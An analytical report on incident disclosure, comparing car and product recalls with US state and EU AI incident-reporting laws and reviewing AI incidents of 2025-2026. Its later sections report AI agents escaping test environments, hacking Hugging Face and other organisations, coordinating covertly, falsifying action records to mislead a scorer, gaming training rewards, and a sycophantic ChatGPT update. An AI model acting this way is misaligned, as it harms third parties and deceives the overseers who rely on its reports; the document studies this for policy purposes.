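After a crash in California killed four people in August 2009, Toyota recalled several models because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, and assured the public that it had fixed the root cause. It already knew that some pedals could stick on their own, and that mats could also trap the pedal in some cars it hadn't recalled. Toyota had planned to change the pedal's design in its American cars, but it canceled the change so that NHTSA wouldn't find out about the sticking, and told staff not to put the cancellation in writing. It recalled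 the sticking pedals in January 2010.

### Prison for failing to report

Household goods come under a stricter law than cars. A company's directors, officers and agents share its duty to report hazards to the CPSC, and they can go to prison for knowingly breaking it. The first people sent to prison for this were two executives who sold dehumidifiers made by Gree, a Chinese manufacturer.

Charley Loh and Simon Chu were part owners of Gree USA and served as its chief executive and chief administrative officer. By September 2012 they had received several reports that the company's dehumidifiers could catch fire, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. They kept selling the dehumidifiers for at least six months without telling the CPSC. The evidence included a video of a burning unit, according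 to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* (2025). The recalls that followed linked the dehumidifiers to more than 450 fires.

In November 2023 a jury convicted Chu and Loh of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the CPSC, but acquitted them of wire fraud. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and Loh to 40, and fined them $5,000 and $12,000 respectively. Both appealed, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025), so these outcomes may not be final. Three Gree companies had separately agreed to a $91 million criminal settlement.

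Prosecutors could show that Loh and Chu knew of the fires and had the authority to report them. At GM, no employee could report a safety defect to NHTSA until the three vice presidents had decided that one existed. Personal liability is therefore easiest to enforce in small firms, and large firms can weaken it by dividing knowledge and authority among many people.

It could also make labeling worse. An engineer who writes "safety defect" in an email creates evidence of what her managers knew, so they may discourage her from using the term.

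### The firms that nobody investigated

These files describe only firms that got caught. Prosecutors have no reason to read the emails of a firm that recalls its product promptly or hides a defect successfully. So we can't tell from GM's file how often firms mislabel hazards, or whether committees usually slow them down.

Suppose 100 firms each discover a dangerous fault, 80 of them use several layers of committees, and ten wait years to act. Even if committees make no difference, investigators who study only those ten will find committees at about eight of them, and may well blame the committees for the delay. To learn whether committees cause delay, the investigators would also have to study the 90 firms that acted promptly.

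Hindsight adds to the problem, because investigators who already know which fault was deadly can easily pick out the warnings about it. In 2005 those warnings were mixed in with reports of other faults. GM's staff presumably labeled thousands of those other faults as unrelated to safety, and were usually right.

Luck also affects which cases come to light. In 2011, GM settled a claim over a fatal Tennessee crash without the faulty switch becoming public. A change to the switch was exposed two years later only because a lawyer persisted and an expert compared the switches.

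### How an AI developer could mislabel an incident

GM's case shows that a long delay can begin before anyone decides to hide anything. The same could happen at an AI developer.

Suppose a model under test connects to a computer outside its test environment. An engineer notices, finds that someone set up the network wrongly, and logs the event as a configuration error. The label is accurate, but it means the event goes to the network team, who correct the setting and close the case the same afternoon. Nobody checks what the model did on the other computer, because that isn't the network team's job. The computer's owner doesn't find out about the connection, even though no one has lied.

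Staff at an AI developer could call misbehavior a bug, a false alarm, a known limitation or an interesting research result instead of a safety incident. AI developers also have much less experience than carmakers in judging which odd events are dangerous, so honest mistakes should be more common.

Penalties for concealment are unlikely to prevent these mistakes. A developer could instead have someone outside the responsible team review a sample of the events that staff have labeled harmless. Reviewers who had to examine every odd event would soon be as overwhelmed as NHTSA's complaint readers. The developer could also record who chose each label, when, and whether anyone objected to it, as the manager who worried about the Cobalt's steering did.

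NHTSA's settlement with GM contains another rule worth copying, which bars GM from postponing a meeting about a possible recall because it hasn't yet found the exact cause or a remedy. AI developers often can't explain why a model did something, so they may need this rule even more than carmakers do.

Outsiders who read an incident report should check when its timeline begins. If it starts when the safety team opened a case, it may leave out the months when another team had already recorded the event under a different name.

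## What the law requires AI developers to report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and the European Union has a similar rule. All four mostly cover harm that has already happened, so an AI developer could recognize a dangerous event immediately and still have no legal duty to report it. By contrast, GM saw nothing to report for years because its engineers had decided that the ignition switch was not a safety defect.

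### The four laws

The three state laws share most of their wording. Each applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's law, SB 53, came first. It defines a "large" frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the state can fine only the large ones for not reporting. New York and Illinois make the same distinction.

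New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite much of it to match California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Dunne (2026) thinks the three states probably coordinated, each adding to a shared core.

The EU AI Act's reporting duty applies to makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US states' threshold.

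| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
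| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
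| Are reports public? | No | No | No | Generally not |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for safety staff | None in the act itself | Yes, for safety staff | Yes, under general EU rules |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The New York entries come from the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the codified *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The Illinois entries come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

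Some of the Illinois duties start later. Large developers have until January 1, 2028 to publish a safety framework and begin yearly independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits check compliance with the law's section on frameworks, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor might still find an unreported incident, because the developer must follow its framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to incidents.

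The state AI laws cover any frontier model, released or not, so a developer can't avoid reporting an incident merely because the model was still in testing. The reporting forms must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Recall law, by contrast, generally exempts products that never left their maker's control.

The reports can be very short. A developer must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. None of the three laws requires the developer to report when it first knew of the incident, although the reporting deadline is counted from that date. An authority that receives a report on June 30 about an incident on March 1 can't tell from the required contents whether the report is on time. The states could probably ask for that date anyway, and New York's law has a section on rulemaking that might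 make this easier.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The states define a critical safety incident in the same way, as any of four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury. (The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.)
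- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

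Under these laws, only deception can be reportable before anyone is harmed. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt, and by then it might not be able to connect the injury to the theft. The thresholds are also uneven. A loss of control that injures one person is reportable, but a cyberattack by a model that causes $900 million in damage and injures nobody may not be.

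In response to opposition, legislators narrowed some of the categories in California's bill to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. New York and Illinois then adopted the narrower definition.

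The EU also defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and several other developers have signed, adds reporting deadlines that range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. It also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, which comes closer than the American definition to covering a break-in that injures nobody.

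### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the event with the shared definition and concluded that the state laws arguably didn't require a report. (New York's and Illinois's laws weren't yet in force, so in practice only California's could have applied.)

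They quickly rule out the three categories that require actual harm, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves deception, which they divide into three elements that must all be present.

Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since the agents bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task. Arnold and Llerena wrote within days of the disclosure, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

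The law also excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI was testing whether its models could carry out cyberattacks and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, but it wanted the models to attack targets inside the test environment. KQED wrote that the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met.

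They think the hardest part to establish is that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible harm somewhat. This break-in caused limited financial damage and no injuries, which they consider too remote from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the definition.

California's authorities reached a firmer conclusion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His office receives the reports, so developers will probably take its view seriously, but that view isn't a court ruling.

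One can reasonably argue the opposite. The law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents carried out such an attack and evaded control. The incident also only needs to show that a catastrophe is materially more likely than it had seemed, even if the incident itself didn't come close to one. Suppose experts had put the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI cyberattack at 0.5%, then raised it to 1% after learning that agents could escape, find an unknown software flaw and attack a stranger without being told to. Their estimate would have doubled, even though the chance would still be small.

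Arnold and Llerena's argument about deception could also be extended. A developer uses tests partly to monitor what its models can do, so a model that submits stolen answers gives its developer a false measure of its abilities. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. This makes it easier to argue that the agents got around OpenAI's controls, but using a message board without permission isn't necessarily deceptive. A court could reasonably decide either way, and a developer that wants to stay silent can choose the interpretation that doesn't require it to report.

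### A suspected hazard and a proven incident

Recall law requires companies to report much earlier, sometimes after only a suspected hazard or a near miss. An AI law modeled on it would require developers to consider what an AI system's behavior could do if it happened again, for example in a hospital's computers.

New York and Illinois seem to move in this direction, because a developer must report once it has reason to believe that an incident has occurred. According to Route Fifty, California's rule applies only when an incident has definitely taken place. The change affects how sure a developer must be, but not what counts as an incident. A developer with evidence that its model probably caused a death after escaping its control must report in New York within 72 hours, without waiting for proof. But if the model got into a hospital's computers and hurt nobody, the developer may have nothing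 to report even if it is certain of the facts, unless the model also used deception in the way the law describes.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell without further investigation whether a model was deceptive or an incident shows increased risk. They think it makes little sense to require those answers before a report, since one purpose of a report is to start that investigation. They would extend reporting to events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or expose failures of safety or security. They also think developers should report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed.

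But a broader rule could produce too many reports. A developer that runs 10,000 test sessions a week, with odd behavior in 1% of them, could have to file 100 reports a week. A small state office could easily end up ignoring most of them, as NHTSA did with drivers' complaints. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by keeping most reports brief and giving developers more time to file all but the most urgent. For less serious events, they favor periodic summaries, which developers could anonymize.

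The states already require large developers to send the authorities a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A summary might mention a break-in during testing. But the requirement covers "any" assessment and doesn't specify how thorough an assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that such duties can reward developers for assessing risks less rigorously, or not at all. Polinsky and Shavell found the same problem with product testing.

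All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer whose incident falls outside the definition is therefore in much the same position as Grossman's apple seller, who could stay silent but couldn't lie.

### Whether the fines are large enough

The basic disclosure inequality, q(L + K) > L, shows how little a $1 million fine can do. Rearranged, it gives the detection probability q above which disclosure pays, for a given disclosure cost L and concealment penalty K:

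q > L / (L + K)

Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lost business, legal fees and extra security work, and the only penalty for hiding it is a $1 million fine. The developer then gains by disclosing only if its chance of being caught is above 50/51, or about 98%.

| Total penalty for concealment | Disclosure pays if the chance of detection is above |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum) | 98% |
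| $3 million (a repeat violation in New York or Illinois, or a first violation in all three states) | 94% |
| $10 million (the maximum in the earlier version of SB 53) | 83% |
| $51 million (a $1 million fine plus $50 million in extra lawsuits and lost trust) | 50% |
| $201 million (a $1 million fine plus $200 million in extra lawsuits and lost trust) | 20% |
| $600 million (the EU's maximum for a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion) | 8% |

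Lawsuits and lost trust matter much more than the American fines. If they cost a developer $50 million, a $1 million fine would lower the threshold only from 50% to 49.5%. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to change a developer's decision by itself, but regulators seldom impose it, so a developer would discount it.

Only the extra cost of being caught hiding an incident belongs in K. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 even though the company had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. A lawsuit over the incident itself is part of the disclosure cost. If a developer expects such a lawsuit to cost another $50 million once the incident becomes known, however it becomes known, L rises to $100 million and the threshold with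 a $1 million fine goes up to 99%. Suing a developer over an incident it disclosed can therefore make the next developer less willing to come forward, unless those that hide incidents clearly fare worse. (It also gives developers a reason to prevent incidents, which the inequality ignores.)

A reporting duty may still increase disclosure by more than its fine alone would. Customers, employees and investors may tolerate a company that kept quiet when the law allowed it, but lose confidence in one that broke the law. That loss of trust would raise K. Some companies will also obey a clear law without weighing the consequences. Both effects are weaker if the company can plausibly argue that the law didn't apply.

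The fines don't clearly grow with delay, either. Each law ties the amount to the severity of the violation, and none sets a daily rate for a late incident report. New York's and Illinois's laws do set a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement with basic facts such as the developer's owners and contact details. The states could also set a daily fine, at a much higher rate, for late incident reports.

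### Reporting in confidence

Reporting an incident to a state should cost a developer much less than announcing it, because the report is exempt from public records laws. Suppose an incident has a 30% chance of becoming public anyway, which would cost the developer $50 million, and a confidential report costs $100,000 to prepare. If the developer reports, its expected cost is $15.1 million ($100,000 plus 30% of $50 million). If it stays silent and would be fined $1 million if the incident became public, its expected cost is $15.3 million (30% of $51 million), so even that fine is enough to make reporting the cheaper choice.

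This result depends on the state keeping reports confidential. California can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, although it must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. If the developer thinks that a report would raise the chance of publicity from 30% to 35%, reporting costs $17.6 million on average. That outweighs the fine, so the developer stays silent.

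Confidentiality also limits what outsiders learn. None of the state laws requires a developer to tell the victims of an incident, and the public will see only yearly summaries with anonymous, combined figures. California is to produce these from January 1, 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois by 2029. The summaries may contain little information if few developers report anything, since the authorities must also leave out whatever would compromise trade secrets or security.

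Arnold and Llerena want governments to share more information. They point out that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, did much of the useful early analysis of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had published an account of it. They also note that voluntary reporting puts companies that disclose at a disadvantage, because they face more scrutiny than companies that don't.

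### Employees and other sources of detection

Because the fines are small, the laws depend heavily on the chance that somebody other than the developer will reveal an incident. Members of the public can report incidents in all three states, but employees are a better source because a victim may not know that an AI model was responsible.

California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Both laws protect reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and Illinois also protects reports to its emergency agency. Neither law protects an employee who goes to a journalist. Unlike Illinois, California shifts the burden of proof to the developer once an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to, for example,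 a dismissal. The developer must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

The definition of a covered employee may leave out the people most likely to notice an incident first. If a model gets out through a badly configured network, the network engineer who finds the problem probably isn't responsible for critical safety incidents. Both laws leave each state's general whistleblower protections in place, but those may not help much if the developer did nothing illegal. Even a covered employee must reasonably believe that the information reveals either a violation or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A narrow definition of an incident weakens protection for people who might expose one, because hiding an incident that isn't reportable doesn't violate the reporting duty, and the employee then has to rely on the danger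 provision.

All three laws also let the Attorney General seek fines from a large developer that doesn't follow its published safety framework, though Illinois requires a framework only from 2028. A developer that promised in its framework to disclose break-ins during testing could be fined for failing to do so, even if the break-ins weren't critical safety incidents. Outsiders can also check whether a developer follows its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its framework required, according to Fortune (2026). But a developer can avoid such fines and accusations by promising less in its framework.

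### Changes under way

In August 2026, OpenAI called for California's SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the company had previously opposed the law. The request is consistent with OpenAI's self-interest, because it had already suffered most of the harm from disclosing its incident, and a wider duty would expose its competitors to the same harm when their models misbehave. OpenAI may also sincerely think the law is too weak.

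Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

Newsom has since moved closer to Wiener's position. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to speed up work on two new laws, one on independent organizations that verify AI safety and the other on a registry of AI auditors. He also asked a group of experts how to update the state's AI safety laws. The resulting proposals, announced on November 18, would expand incident reporting and have the state set minimum safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Developers would need independent testing during training as well as before release.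 The state could order a model shut down in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

These are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to act on them. Independent testing during training might matter more for incident disclosure than a wider reporting duty. Testers with access to a model before its release could learn of incidents that the developer would rather not report, which would raise the probability of detection where it is lowest.

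California also has to decide how to apply its existing law, SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by Ziosi and 12 coauthors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the government ways to check what they say. One of the early choices the report lists for California is how to sort and prioritize information about incidents. The report also says the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One coauthor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

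In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, compares the three state laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to tell developers exactly how to build their models, but a weaker one for keeping the reporting duty narrow, since lawmakers need to hear about new kinds of incident to keep up with the technology.

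Other states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and says that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. According to Duball's October 2026 article, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, President Trump has instead set out a safety framework under which companies regulate themselves. The article also mentions reports of a widening Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers.

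Federal rules could replace the state duties in two ways. Each state law lets developers follow a federal reporting standard instead if the state has designated it as equivalent or stricter, though a voluntary framework is unlikely to qualify. Congress could also override the state laws with a weaker federal law, and SB 53 explicitly doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

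## How AI developers disclosed incidents in 2025 and 2026

The reporting laws arguably didn't cover the best-known AI incidents of 2026, so developers largely chose what to disclose and when. Their choices are a small test of what recall research predicts. The table lists the incidents with the clearest dates. Developers themselves supplied most of the dates on which they first learned of an incident.

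| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who revealed it first | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI update makes ChatGPT flatter its users | April 24–28, 2025 | By April 27, 2025 | Users, within days | Some testers had doubts before the release |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | July 20, 2026 | Hugging Face on July 16, without knowing whose agents they were | OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since late May |
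| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki | Apparently before the Hugging Face break-in | Disputed | Outside researchers, by early September 2026 | OpenAI may have known for weeks |
| Anthropic's Claude models break into three organizations | From April 2026 | July 24, 2026 | Anthropic on July 30 | Anthropic withdrew its first explanation |
| An earlier Claude model attacks a real target | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic on September 9 | Anthropic's first search had missed it |

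### A rollback in full view

OpenAI's rollback of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 is the closest an AI developer has come to a product recall. The update made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a day-by-day account of how the company released and withdrew a sycophantic model update. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By comparison, a carmaker has 60 days just to write to owners about a recall.

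OpenAI had little choice about admitting GPT‑4o's sycophancy problem. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and VentureBeat (2025) reports that complaints were widespread before the company published its first statement on the night of April 29. The economic models and the car records both predict quick disclosure when a problem is almost certain to be detected and cheap to repair, as this one was.

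OpenAI did have a choice about how much to explain. Willison (2025), who blogs about AI, had criticized its first statement as "relatively thin" but was delighted by the longer one of May 2. In the longer statement, OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off before the release. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because its other tests looked good and people in a small trial liked the new version. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the testers' doubts. But OpenAI had already suffered most of the bad publicity by then, so the admission hurt it less than it would have a week earlier.

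### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The company had told the police. It didn't know which model was responsible, but suspected either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into misbehaving or a freely downloadable one. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

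OpenAI's August technical report describes how the two companies made the connection. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to a test of its models' hacking abilities. The next day, they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

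OpenAI told the public one day after making the connection, which is very fast by the standards of product recalls. But Hugging Face already had the server name, so staying silent would have worked only if Hugging Face failed to follow an obvious clue. The case fits the economic models' prediction that developers will disclose internal incidents when a victim has started to investigate, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

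OpenAI's first announcement left out a lot. The company wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but didn't mention any earlier warnings (OpenAI, 2026). Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing. On July 28, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement, and Hugging Face published a 23-page report (Fortune, 2026). In the bullet points, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services during the attack, and a few more in other tests.

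The dates in OpenAI's August report make it possible to calculate the delay from several starting points, as with GM's ignition switch.

| Starting point | Date | Days until OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Late May | About 56 |
| An alert leads staff to a hacking test, which they allow to continue | June 27 | 24 |
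| Another alert leads staff to discover that agents have taken control of an internal software server | July 5 | 16 |
| An alert leads staff to the agents' later activity | July 19 | 2 |
| Staff connect the agents with Hugging Face | July 20 | 1 |

OpenAI couldn't have disclosed the break-in on the first three dates because it hadn't happened yet. But its staff already knew that models had got past safeguards in ways that could have caused harm, so those events were safety incidents too.

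After the July 5 incident, OpenAI quietly took the server offline, canceled the agents' access and told the maker of the server software about a flaw the agents had exploited. It resumed testing on July 7, and the next day the agents found another way onto the internet. The repair had blocked one route but hadn't changed the models' tendency to look for others. Recall research predicts this order, with the cheap repair first.

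OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July 5 alert didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May, or understand its importance. At GM, too, different groups of employees each knew only part of the problem. OpenAI's account suggests that it failed to recognize the danger, but the company is describing its own conduct, and no outsider has checked how it handled the warnings.

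OpenAI used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. When it later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The nonprofit evaluator METR published an independent report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The figure of about 700 attacking agents comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's report gave no number, but the company confirmed METR's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

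METR also corrected OpenAI's July statement that the agents were looking for the solutions to their test. It found that they had already worked out the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, because they expected the scorer to check how they had reached those answers. Many therefore looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. Roughly 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications, which strengthens the argument that the agents deceived their developer within the meaning of the state laws.

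### Anthropic's search of its logs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The search began on July 23 with 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which the models broke into the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected by mistake.

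Anthropic informed its partner and tried to reach the victims on July 27, then told the public on July 30. By then it had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, Claude uploaded malicious software to a public library of computer code. The library's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 computers had already run it.

These disclosures are the hardest to reconcile with the basic economic model. The victims weren't investigating, so detection seems to have been unlikely, yet Anthropic came forward six days after finding the incidents. It may have feared a very large penalty for concealment, or it may have had motives that the model leaves out. Detection was also becoming more likely by then. Hugging Face's experience had given other companies a reason to check for intrusions by AI agents, and Anthropic's testing partner would have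 to learn what had gone wrong. Once Anthropic had told the victims, it could no longer rely on the incidents staying secret.

The search had missed some records. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. On September 9, it reported that it had found no other case as serious.

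In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic withdrew its explanation of the first three incidents. In July it had described them mainly as operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. After further tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

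Communication staff cite the risk of such corrections as a reason to say little early in a crisis. But Anthropic could have published the facts in July and explained them later. The first accounts of the GPT-4o update, the Hugging Face break-in and the Claude incidents were all more favorable to the developer than the later ones. This could reflect bias, or longer investigations may simply turn up more mistakes. Either way, a developer's first account is likely to understate the developer's share of the blame.

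### What outsiders revealed

By early September, independent researchers had published evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German coding forum and used it to exchange messages. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* on September 4 that OpenAI was investigating. The next day, MacDonald (2026) noted in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the takeover before Reuters covered it that week. The company has since acknowledged what happened. It had kept quiet for weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*.

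Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that OpenAI knew about the forum before the Hugging Face break-in. His evidence includes visits to the site from OpenAI's IP addresses just before the agents' activity stopped. These visits are suggestive, but an IP address doesn't show who was visiting or how much they understood.

The forum and Hugging Face incidents are useful to compare because they involved the same company and similar behavior at about the same time. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim was already investigating, within a day of discovering it. It didn't publicly mention the forum takeover until outsiders did. This is what we would expect if companies are more likely to disclose incidents that others are likely to detect. However, the forum takeover also did less harm than the break-in, so OpenAI may have thought it too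 minor to announce.

A government tester was the first to report another incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on August 4 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for this test. Anthropic didn't control the test, so it couldn't have kept the incident secret.

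Anthropic's post also describes a rollback that outsiders could not have noticed. In February 2026, the company discarded only three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, because the model had begun to game its training rewards. The model had not yet reached any customers, so under the device rules the correction would count as a stock recovery, which a maker needn't report. The post, published about six months later, presented the rollback as evidence of Anthropic's care.

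The best evidence of what developers don't disclose comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most about a third of the incidents. Recall researchers can almost never compare what a company told investigators with what it told the public.

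The proportion is hard to interpret because many of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, or OpenAI may still have been investigating them. Comparing the severity of the disclosed and undisclosed incidents would help. OpenAI's record looks fairly good if it published the serious incidents and left out the rest, but much worse if it published the ones outsiders had noticed.

### Following a leader or heeding a warning

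OpenAI's announcement started a run of disclosures that looks like a recall cluster. After Anthropic and the UK institute made their disclosures, Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google then confirmed a similar incident, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

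Carmakers that announce recalls close together seldom recall the same part, but the AI disclosures all concern models that got into real systems during tests. This similarity makes it more likely that developers read about OpenAI's incident and checked whether their own models had done the same.

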